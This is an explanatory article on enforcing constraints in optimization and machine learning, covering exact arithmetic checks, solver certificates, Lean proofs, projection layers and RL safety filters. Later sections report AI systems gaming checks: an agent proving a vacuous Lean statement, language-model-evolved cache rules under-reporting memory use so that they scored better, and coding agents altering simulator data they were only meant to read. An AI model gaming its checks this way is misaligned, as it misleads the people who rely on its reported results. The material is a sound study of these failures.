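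An interval can also represent a whole range of inputs, so that a check covers every point in the range instead of only sampled ones. Evaluating cos(20πx) for all x from 0 to 0.1 gives an interval from −1 to 1, so a check that requires positive values would not accept the function. In *A computer-assisted proof of Kuperberg's six-cylinder conjecture*, Matić and Radoičić (2026) proved that at most six non-overlapping cylinders of radius 1 can touch a ball of the same radius. They divided the problem into 2,954,984 cases and used a program to verify, in each case, that an inequality holds throughout a box of possible values.

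If a quantity is too hard to calculate, a program can use a bound that errs on the strict side. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* uses a problem with about 7 million variables, in which any feasible solution proves a limit on how fast the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices grows. One term in the constraint has no formula, so the researchers replaced it with an upper bound. This makes the constraint harder to meet, so any solution that passes is valid. The replacement works like a safety margin whose size the program calculates for each candidate. The researchers lowered the proven limit on the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

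### Certificates that anyone can check

Checking a solution exactly shows that it is feasible, but not that it is optimal. To show that it is optimal, a solver can supply a certificate, a short argument that another program can verify without relying on the solver.

Suppose a solver reports that the van can't earn more than €492, even if the firm splits parcels, and gives a price of €0.48 per kilogram as the certificate. At that price, the charges on a legal load total at most €480. A earns €12 more than its charge, C earns exactly its charge and B earns €12 less, so a load can earn at most €12 more than its total charge. No legal load can therefore earn more than €492.

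This method proves a valid limit even if the price is wrong. At €0.47, the charges come to at most €470, A has €18 left and C has €5, which proves a limit of €493. A solver can therefore find the price with fast floating-point arithmetic and use exact arithmetic only for the short check. The resulting limit is true whatever errors the solver made, and only slightly weaker. Hoen and Gleixner explain that this kind of correction requires finite bounds on the variables, such as the rule that the van can carry at most one of each parcel.

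We can prove that €480 is the most the van can earn from whole parcels by checking two cases. If it carries C, it has room for B but not A, so it earns at most €420. Without C, it earns at most €480. SCIP's certificates consist of steps of this kind: adding inequalities together, rounding limits down where all the quantities are whole numbers, and dividing the problem into cases.

In *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) consider it currently impossible to verify a program as complex as SCIP. A certificate checker is much simpler, and one checker for SCIP's format has been formally verified. The certificates do not yet cover the steps that simplify the problem before the main search, although a separate certificate confirms that the final solution satisfies the original constraints.

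Eifler and Gleixner (2021), in *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming*, found that producing and checking certificates roughly doubled the total time on easy problems and increased it by about half on numerically difficult ones. Nearly all the extra time went into producing the certificates, as checking them took less than a second on average. One certificate showed that older software had correctly reported that a problem had no solution, but for an invalid reason.

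### How much slower exact solving is

Doing every step in rational arithmetic is too slow for most problems, so exact solvers use it sparingly. Eifler and Gleixner's solver first evaluates each constraint in floating-point arithmetic and computes a bound on the rounding error. If a solution satisfies or violates the constraint by more than that bound, the answer is certain. The solver rechecks borderline cases in exact arithmetic instead of rejecting them, so the error bound acts as a safety margin without excluding valid solutions.

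SCIP 10.0, released in November 2025, was the first version to offer users an exact mode. This mode handles linear problems with whole-number variables and applies no tolerances. Hojny and colleagues compared it with ordinary SCIP on the 240 problems of a standard benchmark, running each three times with a two-hour limit.

| Mode | Runs solved | Average time on runs that all three solved |
|---|---|---|
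| Exact | 161 | 798 seconds |
| Floating-point, with the same features | 235 | 223 seconds |
| Floating-point, default | 342 | 118 seconds |

The reported slowdown for exact mode is three to four times with the same features, and around ten times compared with the default. The second figure is probably too low, because it includes runs that exact mode had not finished at the two-hour limit. Much of the gap comes from features that exact mode lacks but researchers could still add.

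The number of problems that exact solvers can solve has grown unevenly. In 2021, Eifler and Gleixner solved 47 of the same 240 problems, or 20%, while the previous exact solver solved 17. The 161 runs that SCIP 10.0 solved are 22% of its total, though the two studies used different computers.

Solvers may be able to avoid more of the exact computation. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) proves that, for problems without integer variables, floating-point arithmetic with enough digits and suitable tolerances takes the same steps as exact arithmetic and returns the same solution. The right settings depend on the problem, so the software still checks each result in rational arithmetic.

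### From a search to a formal proof

The strictest check is a formal proof, in which a computer verifies every logical step. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes how Georgiev and colleagues developed one of AlphaEvolve's discoveries into a Lean proof. The discovery concerns the finite-field Kakeya problem, which uses the numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and arithmetic starts again at 0 after p − 1. In three dimensions, these numbers form a grid of p³ points. The task is to find the smallest set of points that contains a complete line in every direction.

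AlphaEvolve wrote programs that construct such sets, and the evaluator scored them on many large primes. This was a sampled check, so a construction could have worked on the tested primes and failed on others. One construction works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and shows that

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points are enough. For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points.

Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived formulas for the sizes of the sets and proved them. The researchers compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case they also had AlphaProof, another Google system, translate the proof into Lean, which ruled out errors for every untested prime.

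This did not work in four or five dimensions. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. The proof also gave only an approximate formula for the size, so the researchers could not compare the formula with exact counts. They checked the proofs by hand.

Formal proof has since become practical for much harder mathematics. *Numina Fuse* (2026) describes a Lean proof, about 650,000 lines long, of the Kakeya conjecture in ordinary three-dimensional space. AI agents wrote proofs, while people wrote and reviewed statements. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so an agent free to add one could assume the theorem. To rule this out, a script confirms that the main theorem relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

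### Searching loosely and checking at the end

Exact checks are more practical if the program applies them only to the finished result, as Lange and colleagues recommend. A looser score can also guide the search better. When Georgiev and colleagues searched for arrangements of touching cylinders, a score based on distances made the search faster and more successful than counting the number that touch exactly. An exact count doesn't increase as two cylinders move closer together until they touch.

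The approach works if a small change to the solution is certain to make it satisfy the constraints and worsens the objective by less than the claimed improvement, as when shrinking circles removes their overlaps. It also works if an exact solution can be proved to exist nearby, as with the seven cylinders.

For problems with whole-number choices, exact SCIP tries to repair approximate solutions by keeping the rounded choices and recalculating everything else exactly. In Eifler and Gleixner's tests, this succeeded 47% of the time on easy problems and 26% of the time on numerically difficult ones. It fails when the choices satisfy the constraints only because of the slack. For example, an approximate solution may ship goods from a facility whose switch rounds to "closed", which no exact plan can do.

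The final check can also reveal that the score was wrong. *NeuralCert* (Roeling, 2026) used neural networks to search for functions that yield bounds on the gaps between prime numbers. One function appeared to score above 8, and it passed the available plausibility checks because the score stayed below a known theoretical ceiling and did not change on a finer grid. An exact reconstruction failed because inconsistent numerical integration had inflated the score. There was nothing to repair, and Roeling certified a value of 8.000065 only by switching to a known family of functions.

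On another of Roeling's problems, exact checking barely worsened the result. The task was to make the last point at which a certain kind of function changes sign as small as possible. The search found a value of about 0.572588699, and the certified bound is 0.572588700. An exact method for counting a polynomial's roots confirmed, without sampling, that the function never becomes negative beyond that point.

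A final check can reject a false solution, but it can't recover a real one if a loose constraint led the search away from it, as happened with the wireless networks. Checking during the search as well is safer. Exact SCIP stores approximate solutions, repairs the most promising ones first, and accepts a solution only after it passes an exact check.

### When the check is exact but the statement is wrong

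An exact check is useful only if it checks the intended statement. In the Kakeya project, one Lean statement assumed that a family of tubes filled out a flat plank exactly, which can never happen. An "if P, then Q" statement is true whenever P is false. The agent used this to prove the statement, and Lean correctly accepted the proof, although it established nothing about tubes.

The team corrected the statement, proved it again and certified that its conditions can hold. Such a certificate rules out impossible conditions, but it does not show that the conclusion is as strong as intended.

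The risk is greater when the same system writes both the statement and the proof. For *Four-digit Kaprekar dynamics in odd bases* (2026), researchers gave the AI system AxiomProver their theorems in ordinary mathematical language, and it produced both the Lean statements and the proofs. There is no sign that it made the theorems easier. But if training rewards a system for every proof that Lean accepts, a slightly easier translation earns the same reward for less work. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the original, though the statement is much shorter than the proof.

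A second checker does not solve this problem. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) verifies a counterexample with two programs and warns that a mistake in their shared specification would affect both. The paper therefore lists which step of the proof uses each of the 16 statements the programs check.

Translation can also expose mistakes in the original. In *Ax-Prover* (2025), a researcher and an AI system formalized a published result from cryptography in two working days. They found that the argument took the smallest element of sets that could be empty, and they added the missing condition.

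An exact check also assumes that its input data are correct. Adding up customers' figures in rational arithmetic proves only that the typed weights total at most 1,000 kg. If the customers' scales can read up to 1% low, the firm still needs a margin for measurement error and must keep the typed total at or below 990 kg.

Some requirements, such as that an answer be harmless, have no exact form. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited to problems with well-defined numerical objectives. A program can verify exactly that a cost model's score for an answer is below zero, but the score may be wrong. A margin would help only if developers knew how large the model's errors can be, including on the unusual answers that training tends to produce.

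## Constraints built into the solution itself

Margins and exact checks reject a bad solution after the optimizer produces it. Designers can also choose a format that cannot express a bad solution, or have a fixed program correct every output before it takes effect. The optimizer then gains nothing by producing a solution outside the feasible set, because only the corrected solution is scored.

### Choosing what the optimizer controls

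Suppose the delivery planner outputs an ordering of the parcels instead of a load. A fixed routine goes through them in that order and loads each one that still fits. The order A, C, B gives a load of A and B, because the routine skips C, which would bring the weight to 1,100 kg. The order C, A, B gives a load of B and C. No order overloads the van, and the best load is still available, because an order that starts with the parcels in that load loads all of them. In a reparameterization like this one, the optimizer controls different variables, and a fixed rule turns them into a solution.

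Neural networks often use softmax to build constraints into their outputs. Suppose a network divides an investor's money among three assets and outputs the numbers 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their total, which gives shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. Whatever the network outputs, the shares are positive and add up to 1, apart from rounding error. But if the investor also wants at most 40% in any one asset, softmax doesn't enforce that limit, because its formula doesn't include a cap.

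### Moving an answer to the nearest feasible one

Projection replaces an infeasible answer with the closest feasible one. If the network's raw answer is 60%, 50% and 20%, the total is 130% and two shares are over the cap. The closest answer that satisfies both rules is 40%, 40% and 20%. With many constraints, finding the closest point is itself an optimization problem, which the program has to solve for every answer.

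Projection can also hinder learning. If the network lowers its first number from 60% to 55% and the projected answer stays the same, training has no gradient to indicate whether less of that asset would be better. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) avoids this by drawing a line from a fixed point inside the feasible set through the raw answer and placing the final answer on that line. The farther out the raw answer lies, the closer the final answer is to the edge of the set, but it never reaches the edge. Different raw answers therefore always give different final answers. However, if the best solution lies exactly on the edge, the network can only approach it.

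The test used 11 assets, each capped at 25%. The table shows the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) after trading costs. RAYEN also moves answers along a line but stops at the edge, while DC3 and HardNet correct the network's output.

| Method | Cap enforced | Sharpe ratio | Run time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | no | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Closest-point projection | yes | 0.44 | 5.81 |
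| DC3 | yes | 0.25 | 8.44 |
| HardNet | yes | 0.46 | 6.87 |
| RAYEN | yes | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Soft-radial projection | yes | 0.70 | 0.76 |

Soft-radial projection's lead over softmax is within the variation between training runs, so the cap itself seems to have reduced performance only slightly. How the cap was enforced mattered more. In a second test, the network sent ride-hailing cars to 150 zones, with at most 10% of the fleet in each. Softmax without the cap and four of the five methods with it each served 84% of demand. The fifth, closest-point projection, served 72%, so its loss came from poorer training rather than from the constraint.

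### Layers that stop after a set number of steps

Developers can make projection the last layer of a network and train the network through it. *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) builds such a layer for convex constraints. The layer alternates between two easier problems, satisfying all the equations and keeping every quantity within its bounds, and converges to the true projection. Because the program stops after a finite number of steps, the output satisfies the equations but may still slightly exceed a bound.

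Projection therefore has a tolerance too. Grontas and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the answer violated no constraint by more than 10⁻³ and its objective value was at most 5% above the optimum. An infeasible answer can have a lower objective value than the true optimum, and they gave no credit for that. By this standard, Pinet solved the vast majority of 1,024 test problems at each of two sizes, the larger with 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints. DC3, which trains with soft penalties and then corrects the output, ran slightly faster, but on the large problems its constraint violations and objective values were too high for its answers to be useful. Both were much faster than a conventional solver.

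The network seems to gain little from the tolerance. *Convex-SKM-Net* (2026) tests a rival layer on a problem of this kind and finds that extra steps reduce the largest violation but barely change the objective. If the violations had been improving the objective, reducing them should have made it worse. For nonlinear constraints, *HardNet++* (2026) proves that violations shrink exponentially with the number of steps if the constraints are smooth enough and meet some other conditions.

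Penalties did worse in direct comparisons. In *PL-KKT-hPINN* (2026), a network trained with a penalty predicted about as accurately as one with a projection layer, but its violations were orders of magnitude larger. In *CAffNet* (2026), a penalty of 100 per unit of violation still left some violations. HardNet also left some, because the test had more constraints than the network had outputs, which its guarantee does not cover.

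A more serious limit is that most of these layers need a convex feasible set. Grontas and colleagues also used Pinet to plan paths for fleets of vehicles, with limits on position, speed and acceleration, but they left collision avoidance to future work. Collision avoidance makes the feasible set nonconvex, because a vehicle may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths can run through it.

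### Replacing an unsafe action

In reinforcement learning, an action filter checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. A car that moves toward a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. At 9 m it has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. The filter must therefore look ahead and allow only actions after which the car can still stop.

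A control barrier function makes the intervention more gradual. Let h be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. The filter requires that h never shrink faster than αh per second, where α is a constant, so h approaches zero ever more slowly and never becomes negative. At 12 m from the wall, h is 2 m. With α = 1, h may shrink by at most 2 m/s, so the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more. The simpler filter would let the car continue at full speed for another fifth of a second.

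If an agent has only a few possible actions, a shield can calculate the risk of each one and hide those that are too dangerous. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent crossing slippery ground beside lava, with the risk threshold set at 0.01 and 0.001. Such a threshold is also a form of slack, and the risk it allows can add up. An agent that took a 1% risk of slipping into the lava on each of a hundred occasions would have a 63% chance of ending up there.

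*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) tested filters on two tasks in which the reward favours breaking the limit. A vehicle had to follow a path that swings 2.5 m to either side, in a lane that allows only 1.8 m. A drone had to fly a loop that reaches a height of 3.5 m, under a ceiling of 3 m.

The PS2-RL method first trains a backup policy to bring the machine quickly into a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it safe. At every step, the filter simulates this backup policy and, from the actions that keep a recovery possible, picks the one closest to the agent's proposal. The backup policy needs no safety proof of its own, because the filter keeps the machine out of any state from which the policy can't recover in simulation.

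The table compares PS2-RL with penalties, a Lagrangian agent and two other filters, CBF-RL and MPS. CBF-RL uses a barrier function, and MPS switches to a recovery policy. Each method had 10,000 test episodes.

| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error (m) | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 | 47.3% | 1.00 |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 | 99.9% | 1.14 |
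| Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 | 58.6% | 1.94 |
| CBF-RL | 100% | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 |
| MPS | 97.8% | 0.68 | 100% | 1.99 |
| PS2-RL | 100% | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 |

The high penalty was almost as safe as PS2-RL, with a worst overshoot of 4 mm for the drone, but it roughly doubled the tracking error in both tasks. Filters can also worsen tracking. CBF-RL was safe but tracked worse than the high-penalty agent. PS2-RL took 0.34 milliseconds per decision for the vehicle and 0.62 for the drone, and training the drone took about 13 hours on one GPU.

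A good enough filter need not reduce performance in the long run. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a perfect filter, which steps in only when an action could lead to a state from which the agent can't be certain of staying safe. Such a filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available to the agent. In the paper's tests with a simulated car, a filter that simulated each action in advance prevented every violation, even during training, and the final reward was at least as high as that of unfiltered agents.

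### When the filter's model is wrong

Those results depend on accurate predictions. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop, so a filter that starts braking 10 m from the wall lets the car hit it at about 4.5 m/s. The guarantee for PS2-RL likewise assumes that the filter has an exact model of how the machine responds, and that it updates its controls fast enough to cover the time between checks.

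A perfect filter is also hard to compute. According to Oh and colleagues, the exact method works for systems with up to about six continuous variables, while their benchmark has more than 40. They therefore also tried a filter based on a neural network's estimate of which states are safe. Agents with this filter still committed some violations, but fewer than agents without a filter.

Even rare errors in a filter can matter. *RECREG* (2026) warns that an agent may get stuck proposing an unsafe action if the action has a high reward and a filter that is still learning allows it by mistake. The paper therefore also builds safety into the agent's learning rule.

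The usual solution is to design for the worst case. A filter that always assumes braking at 4 m/s² leaves enough margin to prevent the crash, but it brakes too early on dry roads. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) adds that a poorly designed shield can make an agent too cautious, because the agent never experiences some situations it could handle.

### Agents that rely on the filter

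An agent that trains behind a filter may not learn to avoid danger on its own. Yun and colleagues switched off the filter of their best drone agent after training, and the drone crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 test episodes. It also followed the loop less accurately, as its position error rose from 0.50 m to 0.84 m. The agent had learned to propose actions that worked well after the filter corrected them.

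One answer is to keep the agent and the filter together as a single system. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, so that the agent learns to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid unnecessary corrections. The survey instead suggests gradually lifting the shield as the agent's own behaviour becomes safe. The drone result shows why developers would first have to test the agent without the shield.

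Adding the filter only after training avoids this dependence but hurts performance. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such a filter can force the agent into safe but poor actions. Yun and colleagues' drone had errors 41% to 45% lower when it trained with the filter than when they added it afterwards. An agent that hasn't trained with corrections may also keep proposing the same unsafe action, so the system switches rapidly back and forth. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found less of this chattering in agents trained with the filter.

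### Limiting what a language model can write

Designers can restrict programs in a similar way. *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027) used the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to evolve rules for managing a cache, a small, fast store for data a computer is likely to need again. When the cache is full, the rule determines what to discard. A simulator compared each rule with discarding the oldest item.

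Each rule had to report how much extra memory it used per item, so that the simulator could check whether another item would fit. The evolved rules under-reported this figure, in some cases listing 16 bytes while using up to 40. With items of 100 bytes, the 24 unreported bytes would let the cache use about 21% more memory than its limit. With items of 4,000 bytes, the excess would be only 0.6%.

The rules showed improvements of 3% to 5.1% in the simulator, but part of this came from the hidden memory, and it is unclear how much. After the researchers corrected the fault by hand, the best rule's improvement ranged from 1.2% to 13.66%, so the two sets of figures are evidently not comparable. The model may also have introduced the fault by mistake, since all fifty rules had it.

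The problem persisted even when the model had a coding agent's tools, which let it read the simulator's code and run tests. None of the ten rules it wrote hid memory, but four changed simulator data that they were only supposed to read. Another had a memory error that the tests never triggered.

In another, very narrow task, a standard rule picked eight items and the model only wrote the code that chose which of them to discard. This prevented violations, but it also prevented nearly all improvement over the standard rule. The best result was 7.76% better than discarding the oldest item, while the standard rule alone was 7.53% better.

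The redesigned system, Vulcan, gives the model more freedom. For caching, the model writes a function that scores each item, and trusted code discards the item with the lowest score. The model can also request statistics, such as moving averages, from a library that people have reviewed. It writes in Anvil, a small language without pointers, memory allocation, recursion or unlimited loops, so its code can't contain memory errors or endless loops. The model also no longer writes the code that reports memory use.

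Developers have to write the surrounding code, which took 62 to 104 lines per task, and the intended limits now depend on that code. For example, it has to count the memory that the requested statistics use. Keeping the last 100 values takes 800 bytes per item if each value is 8 bytes.

In 32 caching tests, Vulcan's rules beat all nine existing methods in two and ranked among the top three in 13. A second task compared Vulcan more directly with an unrestricted search. The model scheduled jobs on cheap cloud computers that the provider can withdraw at any time. With the same number of attempts, Vulcan's schedule saved 1.7 times as much as the unrestricted search's. In a harder version with several regions, it saved about 7% less. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest that the smaller search space helped in the first version because it let the model focus on the decisions that mattered.

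### Requirements without a known feasible set

All these methods need a usable description of what is allowed. Ramirez and colleagues point out that projection, reparameterization and special architectures depend on structure that deep learning problems often lack. Harmless text, for example, lacks this structure. Even identifying the harmless answer closest to a harmful one is hard, because adding or removing the word "not" can reverse the meaning.

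A filter does not need to find the closest safe answer if it has a fallback that is known to be safe. A language model can fall back on a standard refusal, as a car can fall back on stopping. But the filter still needs a test for when to refuse, and for text this is usually a learned cost model. Such a filter will let some harmful answers through, as the car's learned filter let some violations through.

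Developers can also restrict the model's outputs, as Vulcan does. A bank's chatbot that can only choose from 200 staff-approved replies can't write instructions for a weapon. It can still choose the wrong reply, and it can't answer a question that nobody foresaw. When users need free text, Ramirez and colleagues recommend constrained training methods such as the Lagrangian method. This method requires only a differentiable measure of harm, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is harmless.
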